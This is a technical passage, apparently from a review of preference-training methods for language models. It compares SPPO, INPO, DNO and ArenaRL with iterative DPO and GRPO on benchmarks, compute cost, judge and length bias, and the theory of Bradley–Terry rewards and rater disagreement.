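The clearest difference is on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The starting model solved 41.9% of the problems, SPPO 42.7%, Snorkel's model 36.8% and the other DPO run 32.3%. SPPO did better here mainly because the two DPO runs made the model worse at mathematics.

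SPPO's use of averaged win rates distinguishes it in theory but doesn't explain its lead, since it did about as well when it estimated those rates from only two responses. Because PairRM labelled the data for every run in the table, the experiment also can't show whether comparisons are better than scalar scores.

### Separating the loss from the labels

Zhang, Yu and colleagues varied the loss and the labels separately. They started from an 8B Llama 3 model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, and trained it for three rounds, using new prompts in each. They used either the DPO or the INPO loss, and picked the best and worst of eight responses with either a scalar reward model or a preference model of the same size. SPPO needs pairwise scores, so they ran it only with the preference model.

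The last column estimates compute per prompt in units of 100 trillion operations, using the prompt and response lengths from the previous section. The estimate includes 8 calls to the scalar model or 11 to the preference model, as well as the second frozen model that INPO needs after the first round.

| Loss | Labels | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Scalar reward | 28.3% | 24.2% | 2.69 |
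| DPO | Preference model | 28.5% | 29.6% | 3.90 |
| SPPO | Preference model | 32.8% | 29.2% | – |
| INPO | Scalar reward | 37.6% | 34.7% | 2.91 |
| INPO | Preference model | 42.6% | 37.8% | 4.13 |

Replacing the DPO loss with INPO's adds 9.3 points on AlpacaEval and 10.5 on Arena-Hard when the labels come from the scalar reward, and 14.1 and 8.2 when they come from the preference model. Replacing the scalar reward with the preference model adds 0.2 points on AlpacaEval and 5.4 on Arena-Hard under the DPO loss, and 5.0 and 3.1 under INPO's.

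Making both changes adds 14.3 points on AlpacaEval and 13.6 on Arena-Hard. The contribution of each change depends on which is made first. Averaged over both orders, changing the loss adds 11.7 points on AlpacaEval (82% of the gain) and 9.4 on Arena-Hard (69%).

Changing the loss also adds less compute than adding the preference model. It raises the estimated compute by about 8%, from 2.69 to 2.91, while the preference model raises it by 45%, to 3.90. A developer with a scalar reward model could therefore get most of the reported gain without making any pairwise comparisons.

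The effects of the loss function are several times the sampling error, which is about 2 points for a single score on either benchmark. The preference model's contribution is much less certain, because its effects range from zero to about twice the sampling error of the difference between two scores.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues take the preference model's advantage as a sign that dropping the Bradley–Terry assumption matters. But they note that this model also does better than the reward model on RewardBench, a test of how often a model picks the answer that people prefer, so its advantage may simply come from making fewer mistakes. The knockout that selects the training pairs also discards some of the prompts with cyclic preferences, where a general preference model should help most.

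### Why might INPO's loss do better?

INPO's added pull towards the original reference policy explains little of its gain over iterative DPO. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues removed the pull, INPO's AlpacaEval score fell from 37.6% to 35.4% with scalar labels and from 42.6% to 41.6% with the preference model, but it still beat iterative DPO by 7 and 13 points respectively.

Without the pull, INPO is almost the same as IPO. It trains the gap between winner and loser, measured relative to the previous round's policy, towards a fixed number. The iterative IPO that Wu and colleagues describe does the same, though the number may differ. Yet in their experiment IPO ended 2.2 points below iterative DPO, while the INPO paper reports a large gain from nearly the same change.

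The two papers also differ on SPPO. Wu and colleagues say SPPO outperforms IPO because it trains each response towards its own target, not on the gap between two responses. In the INPO experiments, a loss based on gaps beat SPPO by 9.8 points on AlpacaEval and 8.6 on Arena-Hard.

The experiments used different base models, preference models and numbers of responses. Any of these differences could explain the conflict, and so could tuning. Zhang, Yu and colleagues tried five values of INPO's step size η and kept the best, but followed the public code for iterative DPO and SPPO. A similar search for DPO might have closed part of the gap.

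INPO's lead over iterative DPO also depends on the starting model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already gone through preference training and scored 24.8% on AlpacaEval. Iterative DPO raised this to 35.4%, SPPO to 39.2% and INPO to 41.8%. INPO's lead was 6.4 points, less than half the 14.1 points in the first experiment. The researchers suggest that earlier preference training leaves less room for improvement. But INPO reached almost the same score from both starting models, and the gap narrowed because DPO scored 6.9 points higher when it started from the instruct model.

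On six academic benchmarks with known answers, the methods' averages were within 1.2 points of each other. In the first experiment, iterative DPO averaged 58.8, SPPO 59.5 and INPO 60.0, compared with 55.5 for the starting model. When training started from the instruct model, which averaged 57.8, the three methods averaged 57.2, 57.5 and 57.9, respectively. INPO's advantage is therefore mostly in how GPT-4 Turbo judged its responses on the two chat benchmarks.

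### Comparisons or scores in reinforcement learning

ArenaRL challenges the scalar reward more directly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues kept how GRPO turns rewards into updates but replaced the judge's scores with ranks from a seeded knockout tournament. They compared this method with ordinary GRPO and the closely related GSPO, using the same fine-tuned starting model, judge and scoring criteria for all three.

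The experiments covered travel planning, research reports and writing. The first two columns after the method give the win rate in travel planning and the average score on three writing benchmarks. In the research task, many agents reached the length limit before finishing, and the published win rate covers only the finished reports. The last column counts unfinished reports as losses.

| Method | Travel | Writing | Reports finished | Win rate, finished | Win rate, all |
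|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.4% | 72.2 | 32% | 16.7% | 5% |
| GRPO | 16.4% | 73.6 | 17% | 25.2% | 4% |
| GSPO | 17.2% | 73.0 | 21% | 25.2% | 5% |
| ArenaRL | 41.8% | 80.3 | 99% | 64.3% | 64% |

GRPO and GSPO barely improved on the starting model in any of the three tasks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues attribute this to the judge's scores. As the policy improves, the judge scores nearly all of the policy's responses between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1. When they scored the same responses to one prompt several times, the scores for a single response varied about as much as the scores for different responses. GRPO then magnifies these random differences.

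However, ArenaRL had other advantages. Its judge was given each agent's reasoning and tool calls as well as the final answer, while the judge for GRPO and GSPO received only the answer. The evaluation for travel and research also covered the reasoning and tool calls, so only ArenaRL trained on everything the evaluation measured. Qwen3-Max, the judge in training, was also one of the two judges in that evaluation.

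Much of the research result comes from finishing reports on time. GRPO's 25.2% win rate is based on 17 reports from 100 test tasks. A scalar reward of zero for unfinished reports should also teach a policy to finish, so GRPO's failure may be due more to its reward setup than to scalar rewards in general.

Writing is the fairest of the three tests because it involves no tool calls. ArenaRL scored 6.7 points higher than GRPO on writing, and the benchmarks' judges score one answer at a time, so the gain isn't limited to pairwise comparisons. But the gain was uneven, and on open-ended questions ArenaRL scored 79.1, the same as GRPO and slightly below GSPO's 80.1.

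ArenaRL also used more judging. With 16 responses per prompt, its tournament takes 60 judge calls, each covering two agents' work. Scoring each response once takes 16 calls, each covering one final answer. With 60 calls, GRPO could have averaged nearly four scores per response, which would roughly halve the random error, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

Extra judging may not fully explain ArenaRL's advantage over GRPO. A smaller ArenaRL run, which needs only four judge calls with two responses per prompt, won 20.8% of the travel comparisons, against 16.4% for GRPO. But with 250 test tasks, the 4.4-point difference could be chance.

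By contrast, when Song and colleagues trained policies by reinforcement learning, eight calls to their scoring model, IRPM, led to higher accuracy on MMLU-Pro than 32 calls to a pairwise model. IRPM had been trained on preference pairs to separate good responses from bad ones, whereas ArenaRL's baselines used a general model with written instructions. Scalar rewards may work poorly mainly when the judge has not been trained to give them.

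### Fresh samples or a stronger teacher?

Tsai and colleagues re-implemented DNO and compared three rounds of DNO training to offline DPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4o, which was also the judge. These win rates can't be compared with the AlpacaEval scores above, which have a different judge and opponent.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.71% | 6.77% |
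| Supervised fine-tuning | 33.73% | 5.37% |
| Offline DPO | 37.02% | 7.05% |
| DNO, one round | 39.01% | 9.94% |
| DNO, three rounds | 45.32% | 18.44% |

DNO scored 8.3 points higher than offline DPO for Llama and 11.4 points higher for Mistral, but it had much better training data. Offline DPO used existing answers from models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Vicuna-33B, rated by GPT-4, while DNO used the trained model's own answers and new ones from GPT-4o, rated by GPT-4o. DNO also used far more compute, judging by the times in the previous section.

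The ranking also depends on the opponent. Against GPT-4-0613, an older model, offline DPO with Llama scored 66.40%, compared with 64.87% for DNO after two rounds. DNO overtook it only in the third round, with 70.18%.

Tsai and colleagues removed parts of DNO one at a time in a separate set of Llama runs to find out which ones mattered. The table shows the results against GPT-4o, with and without the adjustment for length.

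| Version | Adjusted | Unadjusted | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DNO | 43.90% | 41.77% | 5,324 |
| No GPT-4o answers | 36.97% | 40.91% | 2,648 |
| GPT-4o's answer always wins | 35.17% | 41.99% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that GPT-4o's answer won | 37.98% | 38.62% | 4,802 |
| No pairs from earlier rounds | 35.00% | 41.61% | 2,489 |

The second row is the closest to pure self-play, because the policy trains only on its own responses. Its score of 36.97% is almost the same as offline DPO's 37.02%, which suggests that fresh samples added little without a stronger model's answers to learn from. But the two runs used different data and different amounts of training. Tsai and colleagues note that a proper test, which they didn't run, would train offline DPO on the pairs from DNO's first round with the same number of updates.

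Without the length adjustment, removing the GPT-4o answers lowered the win rate by only 0.9 points, and three of the four changes moved it by less than one point. Nearly all the apparent benefit of the full method therefore comes from the adjustment. It normally lowers the scores of models with long answers, as it did for SPPO (from 31.0% to 28.5%), but here it raised the score of the version with the longest answers and lowered the others. Tsai and colleagues caution that they haven't checked whether the adjustment works for answers this long.

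The last row needs a further correction because its run started from a fine-tuned checkpoint. Another run started from the same checkpoint but kept the earlier pairs, and it scored 44.92%. Removing those pairs therefore lowered the score by 9.9 points, or by 3.5 points without the length adjustment. Keeping earlier pairs has the most consistent support of all the changes, and it requires no new responses or judge calls.

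The number of responses per prompt made little difference to the adjusted score, which was 44.90% with one response, 45.96% with three, 43.90% with five and 44.15% with seven. The scores span 2.1 points and show no trend. The one-response version trained on about a tenth as many pairs as the five-response version. With the lengths used in the previous section, it would need about a seventh as much compute to generate responses and train the policy.

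This is evidence against sampling many responses in DNO with a teacher, but not necessarily in methods without one. When the policy writes only one response, every training pair must include GPT-4o's answer, so the policy's own answers are never compared with each other. With five responses, about half of the pairs consisted of two of the policy's own answers. A method without a teacher needs at least two responses per prompt, and the experiment doesn't test how many more would help.

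ArenaRL, which has no teacher in its reinforcement-learning stage, improved steadily as it sampled more responses per prompt. Its win rate in travel planning rose from 20.8% with two responses to 41.8% with 16. ArenaRL also trained on every response it sampled in these runs, while DNO selects pairs, so sampling more responses gave ArenaRL more training data for each prompt.

The required gap between the winner's and the loser's ratings, like the number of responses, had little effect. Changing it from one point to five moved the adjusted score by at most 2.4 points, even though the widest gap left only about 1% as many pairs. But all the comparisons are uncertain, because two runs with the standard gap of two points scored 37.72% in this experiment and 43.90% in the full version in the table. The two runs came from separate training programs, and the gap experiment capped training at 2,000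 steps per round. The 6.2-point difference between them is about as large as the effect of removing GPT-4o's answers.

### Tuning

Tsai and colleagues tried two learning rates, one ten times the other, and the resulting win rates against GPT-4-0613 differed by 5 to 10 points. This difference is larger than SPPO's 4.3-point lead over the best round of iterative DPO, and at the upper end it is similar to INPO's lead with scalar labels. If Tsai and colleagues chose between the two rates using the same test they report, their final scores are somewhat too high.

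Tsai and colleagues also ran SPPO and online DPO as baselines, tuning only the learning rate. SPPO scored 31.28% and online DPO 29.92%, both below the untrained Llama's 31.71%. But SPPO gained almost 16 points when Wu and colleagues applied it to an earlier Llama model of the same size. Tsai and colleagues draw no conclusions about either method, and these scores are not good evidence that DNO is better. The scores do show that a method can look useless when a team has barely tuned it, which is a risk for every baseline in this section.

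Repeated training runs would show how much of each difference is chance, but they are rare. Tsai and colleagues trained each configuration once and warn against reading much into differences of a few points. The main tables for SPPO, INPO and ArenaRL also give a single score for each method, with no spread across training runs. The sampling errors quoted above cover only the choice of test questions, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the models were trained again.

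### Judges and answer length

In the main DNO runs, GPT-4o wrote the model answers, rated the candidates, judged the test and supplied the opposing answers. Language models tend to give higher ratings to text that resembles their own, so the policy may have gained partly by learning to sound like GPT-4o. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Li and colleagues that measured this bias in other settings. It averaged about 24% when the same model generated the training data and judged the result, and 3–9% when two different models from the same family did so.

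As a partial check, Tsai and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as the rater with open-weight models. With ratings from Llama 3.1 70B, the 8B Llama reached 40.13%, or 62% of the original gain. With ratings from Mistral Large 2, the 7B Mistral reached 16.30%, or 82% of the gain. DNO therefore doesn't need a commercial model to rate the responses. But Tsai and colleagues can't tell whether the missing 38% and 18% of the gains come from poorer ratings or from losing GPT-4o's preference for its own style. They also didn't record which model wrote the teacher's answers in these runs, and GPT-4o still judged the test.

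The SPPO and INPO results are less exposed to this problem, because small open models labelled the training data and GPT-4 Turbo judged the benchmarks. Using a separate judge changed the ranking in Wu and colleagues' tests. PairRM, which had labelled the training data, ranked IPO above SPPO, while GPT-4 Turbo put SPPO 8.5 points ahead. They think IPO had exploited PairRM's bias towards long answers, since IPO's answers averaged 2,760 characters and SPPO's 2,163.

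Length grew most in the DNO runs. Llama's average answer grew from 2,237 to 3,786 characters over three rounds, and about 5% of its final answers reached or nearly reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. Mistral's average answer grew from 1,375 to 7,506 characters. The raters were not told to correct for length, and the length-controlled score only estimates what the win rate would have been with shorter answers. Tsai and colleagues suggest directly comparing answers of similar length, which would show whether the extra text made the answers better.

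Human raters would be a better check, but few of these experiments used any. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that their judges agreed with people 73.9% of the time on travel plans and research reports. This makes it unlikely that ArenaRL's 25-point lead in travel planning is only an artefact of the judges, but differences of two or three points could much more easily be.

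## Would a larger run with a scalar reward do as well?

If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, self-play and a scalar reward have the same optimal response, so any advantage of self-play must come from something other than its game objective. When raters disagree with one another, a scalar reward can favour the wrong response however much compute is used, though it is unclear how often this matters in practice. None of the experiments described here compares self-play with a scaled-up scalar-reward run at equal total compute. The closest evidence comes from studies that scaled up reward-based training alone, where the gains were modest and soon levelled off.

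### What the same compute would buy

In the worked example from the cost section, self-play with an 8B preference model took 530 trillion operations per prompt, and iterative DPO with an 8B scalar reward model took 202 trillion. A developer could use the difference for a larger iterative DPO run instead. Each row of the table shows one change that would use all of it.

| Change to iterative DPO | From | To |
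|---|---|---|
| Responses per prompt | 5 | about 20 |
| Size of the scalar reward model | 8B | 55B |
| Number of prompts | 60,000 | about 157,000 |

The 55B figure assumes the developer downloads the reward model. If the developer has to train the reward or preference model on 60,000 pairs, the same budget is enough for a scalar model of about 29B. If the budget is measured in GPU-hours, it covers only about ten responses per prompt, because generating text is slow.

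A scalar reward model would need about 800 billion parameters to use as much compute as a 70B judge comparing all pairs. Self-play with PairRM already takes fewer operations than iterative DPO with an 8B reward model, so there is no extra compute to move to a larger scalar-reward run.

### When preferences follow Bradley–Terry

Let y* be the response with the highest reward. Under Bradley–Terry, its chance of beating another response y is

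P(y* ≻ y | x) = σ(r(x, y*) − r(x, y)) ≥ ½

because the difference in rewards is never negative. Any opposing policy is a mixture of responses, so it can't beat y* more than half the time either. Always answering y* is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the game without a KL penalty. If no other response ties with y*, it is the only equilibrium, since a policy that sometimes answers something else loses to y* more than half the time.

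This is consistent with Munos and colleagues' example, in which the policy with the higher average reward lost most of its comparisons. That example offered a choice between two fixed policies, whereas a policy that can give any response can always give the one worth 20.

Under Bradley–Terry, a response with a higher reward has a higher win rate against every opponent, so both methods favour the same responses, but the KL penalty makes them do so to different degrees. Suppose the reference policy writes A and B equally often, and A's reward is 2 points higher, so A beats B 88% of the time. With β = 1, the reward objective gives A 88% of the probability and the game gives it 59%. Lowering β to 0.19 in the game raises A's share to 88%. With more than two responses, one value of β may not match the reward objective's probabilities exactly, because win rates level off near 100% while rewards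 can keep rising.

A preference model may still be more accurate than the scalar model a developer has. That would be a reason to use the preference model, but a more accurate scalar model would do just as well.

### When no single reward fits

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* proves that when preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula, Bradley–Terry training finds the rewards whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones in KL divergence. Each pair is weighted by how often it appears in the data. More data and more parameters bring the fitted model closer to these rewards, but they can't remove the remaining gap between the rewards' predictions and the true probabilities.

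In the 70% cycle, the compromise predicts 50% for every pair, which gives an average classification loss of 0.69. A model that predicted the true 70% would reach 0.61, and making the reward model larger would not close that gap.

The paper also describes data in which the problem can't arise. If one process generates the chosen responses and another independently generates the rejected ones, Bradley–Terry fits the resulting preferences exactly. The reward for a response is the log of the ratio of its probability under the first process to its probability under the second. The DPO data for Olmo 3 came close to this design, because a large model wrote the chosen responses and a small one wrote the rejected ones. Data generated this way contains no cycles for a general preference model to learn, whatever people's actual preferences are.

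### When raters disagree

A scalar reward can also go wrong when each person's preferences are perfectly consistent but people differ. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average satisfaction this can cost. In their model, every user assigns each response a utility between 0 and 1, and compares responses by a personal Bradley–Terry formula:

P(user prefers y to y′) = σ(γ(u(y) − u(y′)))

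Here u is the user's utility, and a larger γ makes choices less random. A method's *distortion* is the highest average utility that any allowed policy could reach, divided by the average utility of the policy that the method produces. The allowed policies are all distributions over responses within a fixed KL distance of the reference. The bounds are for the worst possible population of users, and they assume unlimited comparisons and a single prompt.

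Some loss is unavoidable if each user makes only one comparison. Suppose γ is 5, and 11.2% of users value response A at 1 and every other response at 0. The other users value A at 0 and everything else at 0.05. The minority choose A over any alternative 99.3% of the time, while the majority choose the alternative only 56% of the time because the difference in value is small. These effects cancel, so every pair of responses splits evenly. No method can then identify A as the best response from the comparisons, even though its average utility is 0.112 and every other response's is 0.044.

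Gölz and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss for any method with one comparison per user is at least

(γ/2) × (1 + e^(−γ)) / (1 − e^(−γ))

when there are many possible responses. They also prove that Nash learning, the preference game of Munos and colleagues, never does worse than this. For reward maximization without a KL limit, their upper bound is the square of the same expression. Their analysis treats DPO as equivalent to reward maximization.

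| γ | User picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning, worst case | Scalar reward without a KL limit, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

For large γ, the scalar reward's worst case is provably at least about γ, twice the figure for Nash learning. But with γ = 5, even Nash learning is guaranteed to reach only 39% of the best average utility.

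The gap becomes much larger when the policy has to stay near a reference policy. The scalar reward's distortion can then grow exponentially with γ. The table gives each group's utilities in an example of this with γ = 5.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% of users | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Users prefer C to A 97% of the time, C to B 96%, and A to B 71%. There is no cycle, and the majority's order matches the order of average utility. But if C appears in the comparison data more than about 110 times as often as A or B, the reward model mostly fits the comparisons with C. B wins 3.6% of its comparisons with C and A wins 3.2%, so B gets a higher reward than A.

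This error does no harm if the policy can answer C. But if the reference policy writes A and B equally often and almost never writes C, the KL limit keeps C rare, and the policy has to choose between A and B. Maximizing the reward moves it to B, whose average utility is lower than A's by a factor of 6.5. Nash learning moves it to A because it uses the direct comparison between A and B. With γ = 10, the same construction can produce a loss by a factor of more than 600.

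A larger reward model trained on the same data would make the same mistake, and so would iterative DPO if that model labelled the new samples. New human comparisons of responses that the policy writes would correct it in this example, because A would beat B in most of the data. Better data might therefore remove much of the gap without a game, though Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly a scalar reward can do in general when the comparisons come from the reference policy.

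Neither method can recover average utility from one comparison per user. Aiyer and Shao show that repeated comparisons by the same person can. If a response wins W of d comparisons with another, one of their algorithms estimates the difference in that person's utility as

(H(W) − H(d − W)) / γ, where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0

The usual estimate, log(W/(d − W))/γ, where W is the number of wins in d comparisons, becomes infinite when one response wins every time. The new formula gives 2.08/γ for four wins out of four, and its error, averaged over many people, shrinks exponentially as d grows. Another algorithm in the same paper needs only a constant number of repetitions per person on average. Both methods assume that γ is known and the same for everyone.

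Existing data sets rarely contain such repetitions. Aiyer and Shao note that an early release from the chatbot-comparison site LM Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average. For a developer who cares about average satisfaction, paying the same people to make more comparisons could help more than self-play or a larger reward model.

### How common are cycles?

As a baseline, if three raters each rank three responses at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations (5.6%) produce a majority cycle. With many raters, the figure rises to 8.8%. At that rate, an average of about 0.9 of the ten sets of three in five responses would be cyclic, and about 49 of the 560 sets in sixteen responses.

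Real raters agree far more than this, and even slight agreement can eliminate cycles. If 10% of a very large group share one ranking and the others rank at random, the majority follows the shared ranking on every pair. Cycles require a particular pattern of disagreement, such as raters who each prioritize accuracy, brevity and tone in a different order.

The evidence from people is indirect. Wu and colleagues cite the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1969 experiments, in which individual people's choices were sometimes inconsistent, but those choices weren't between responses from language models. They also cite Munos and colleagues' finding that a model that reads both responses can predict preferences more accurately than a Bradley–Terry reward. That finding could have causes other than cycles, such as the benefit of seeing both responses together.

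Counting cycles in single verdicts would exaggerate the problem, because random variation alone can produce them. A judge that tosses a coin for each pair produces a cycle among three responses 25% of the time. Even if Bradley–Terry holds exactly, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, a cycle occurs 13% of the time.

Repeated verdicts on the same three responses can separate real cycles from noise. The condition for a Bradley–Terry fit in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* implies that the two directions around a ring are equally likely:

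P(A ≻ B) × P(B ≻ C) × P(C ≻ A) = P(B ≻ A) × P(C ≻ B) × P(A ≻ C)

In the 70% cycle, the left side is 34.3% and the right side is 2.7%. In the example with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, both are 6.4%.

The same test would work on judges and preference models, and would take little compute compared with training. Wu and colleagues point out that PairRM's scores needn't be transitive, but they don't report how often they form a cycle. A cycle in a judge's verdicts may also be a mistake, caused by position bias for example. Training on it would help only if people's preferences contained the same cycle.

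Most of INPO's gain on chat benchmarks came from its loss function and could be achieved with a scalar reward, which suggests that preference cycles were not the main factor on those benchmarks.

### What happens when reward-based training gets more compute?

The best-known obstacle is *over-optimization*. A learned reward is only an estimate of what people want, and a policy trained on it for long enough produces responses that score higher than they should. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton showed in 2022, in a synthetic setting, that optimizing a learned reward too far lowers true quality. Rafailov and others found the same problem in DPO and related methods in 2024. Self-play can also over-optimize, because a preference model can have systematic errors too.

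In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) directly tested the effect of more compute. They trained more than 20 models, mostly from a 9-billion-parameter GLM4 model, and varied the number of responses, the amount of data, and the sizes of the reward model and policy. They used learned rewards throughout, even for mathematics and programming, where the reward model had trained on answers labelled correct or incorrect.

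The table gives the average score on five tests of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. The starting model scored 50.7. The operation counts come from the formula in the section on PPO, with W as the size of the 9B policy and a value model of the same size.

| Reward model | Responses per prompt | Operations per prompt | Score with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | 4 | 80WL | 52.3 |
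| 32B | 4 | 100WL | 53.5 |
| 9B | 16 | 320WL | 53.0 |
| 32B | 16 | 400WL | 53.6 |

The larger reward model added 1.2 points and used a quarter more compute. Increasing the number of responses from four to 16 added only 0.7 points, with four times the compute. Doing both was barely better than using the larger reward model with four responses. GRPO scores were within 0.3 points of these in every row. Chance could account for some of these small differences, but the results give no reason to prefer 16 responses to four.

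Hou and colleagues tested chat responses on AlignBench, with the reasoning questions removed. The 9B reward model produced better policies than the 32B one, and performance fell when they sampled 16 responses per prompt. They suggest that the larger model may have fitted the noise in human preferences. Developers use self-play for this kind of task, so replacing an 8B preference model with a 55B scalar model may be a poor use of the money. However, the experiment had no self-play run, so it can't show that pairwise comparisons would have done better.

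More prompts also brought little benefit. Hou and colleagues collected over 200,000, and the policy's reward rose steadily throughout training, but its scores on mathematics and programming rose quickly at first and then almost stopped rising. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that raising the share of newly collected prompts from 10% to 20% or 50% made the trained policy noticeably worse, apparently because good prompts were scarce.

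Larger policies also gained less. With a 32B reward model, the average gain on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for a 9B policy to 1.9% for a 200B policy. Results from 7B and 8B models may therefore not hold for much larger ones, and there is no obvious reason why self-play would be different.

Expanding the reward model's training data looked more promising. The model's ability to choose the best of several mathematics solutions improved almost linearly with the number of different questions in that data. For a data set of a given size, having more questions helped more than having more solutions to each question.

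These experiments date from 2024, and developers have since run much longer reinforcement learning. But the large recent runs described earlier mostly used tasks whose answers a program could check, which avoids most of the error in a learned reward. Olmo 3's three extra weeks of training are therefore weak evidence of how far training with a reward for chat quality would scale. Checkable answers don't guarantee a good improvement for the compute used either, as the two reinforcement-learning runs in Tu and colleagues' comparison showed.

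### Do scores bunch together as a policy improves?

Zhang, Chen and colleagues claim that a judge's scores bunch together as the policy improves, until noise hides the real differences. ArenaRL therefore replaces scores with rankings.

GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so a narrow range of scores is not harmful in itself. Scores of 0.80, 0.84, 0.86 and 0.90 produce the same advantages as scores of 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1. The harm depends on how large the noise is relative to the real differences in quality.

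The direct evidence comes from scoring the responses to a single prompt repeatedly, which showed that the noise was about as large as the spread within the group. That spread came from one round of scoring, so it included the noise, and the real differences between responses must have been smaller. One prompt can't show how common the problem is, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues don't report the same measurement for the pairwise judge, whose comparisons could be just as noisy.

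The main results also don't fully fit the explanation. If scores bunch together because the policy has become good, GRPO should help at first and then stall. In travel planning, GRPO finished no better than the starting model, although ArenaRL's large gain from the same start shows that much better responses were possible. This suggests that the judge's scores were uninformative from the beginning, perhaps because the judge saw only the final answers.

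A useful test of scalar rewards would start with a policy that had not learned the task. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained such a model with ArenaRL on searches for nearby places, and its score rose from 0 to 71% in 160 steps. They report no run with scalar rewards from the same starting point. Such a run would have shown whether scalar rewards work while responses still differ widely.

In Hou and colleagues' results, the reward kept rising while the test scores stalled. This is more typical of a policy that learns to exploit the reward model's errors than of a reward model that can't distinguish the responses, because the policy would then have had trouble raising its reward. Comparisons would solve this problem only if the preference model made fewer exploitable errors.

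Averaging repeated scores could reduce the noise without using more judge calls than ArenaRL's tournament. Suppose the standard deviation of the noise is 80% of that of the observed scores. A single score then has a correlation of 0.60 with true quality. The same number of judge calls as the tournament would allow almost four scores per response, and averaging them would raise the correlation to 0.82. Each pairwise call covers two responses, so matching the number of responses read instead would allow 7.5 scores each and raise the correlation to 0.90. These estimates depend on the assumed noise level. If noise accounted for the whole spread in scores, averaging would have no real differences to recover.

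Song and colleagues found that averaging several scores made IRPM more accurate, which supports repeated scoring in practice. But averaging removes only random variation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also blame the judge's preference for long answers, which averaging would not remove.

The other remedy is a scalar model trained to separate good responses from bad ones, as IRPM was. Neither remedy has been tested directly against ArenaRL on ArenaRL's tasks.

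### Choosing the best of 16 answers

A developer can also use the compute after training. In *best-of-16* selection, the policy generates 16 answers to each user's prompt, a preference or reward model ranks them, and the user sees only the top one. Wu and colleagues tried this with PairRM on their Mistral models. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with Snorkel's published model representing iterative DPO.

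| Model | One answer | Best of 16 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.11% | 22.45% | 5.34 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 26.39% | 29.97% | 3.58 |
| SPPO, one round | 24.79% | 28.71% | 3.92 |
| SPPO, three rounds | 28.53% | 32.13% | 3.60 |

With selection, iterative DPO scored 1.4 points higher than SPPO without it, a difference within sampling error. Adding selection after one round of SPPO raised the score about as much as two more rounds of training. The starting model with selection still scored below the model from SPPO's first round without it, so selection did not fully replace training.

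Selection raised the length-adjusted win rates of iterative DPO and SPPO by almost the same amount, so SPPO still led by about two points when both used it. Without the length adjustment, both had a win rate of 34.9% with selection.

Wu and colleagues take SPPO's gain from selecting answers with PairRM as a sign that training had not over-optimized PairRM. The gain shows that PairRM could still pick out answers that GPT-4 Turbo preferred. But iterative DPO gained just as much, so the result doesn't show that SPPO is any more resistant to over-optimization.

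Hou and colleagues also found that, on four reasoning tests, choosing the best of N responses with their scalar reward model brought much larger gains than using the same reward model to train with N responses per prompt. The reward model could pick out better responses than the trained policy usually wrote, so a better training algorithm might produce larger gains from the same scalar reward.

The drawback is that selection takes extra compute for every answer. For the 8B policy in the worked example, writing 15 more answers takes 168 trillion operations, and using PairRM to compare all 16 with each other in both orders takes 230 trillion. After about 25,000 selected answers, the extra compute equals that of the whole SPPO training run. A knockout with 15 comparisons uses less compute, so it reaches that total after about 54,000 answers. Best-of-16 therefore adds little compute for a benchmark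 with 805 prompts, but a popular chatbot would soon use more compute for selection than for another full training run.
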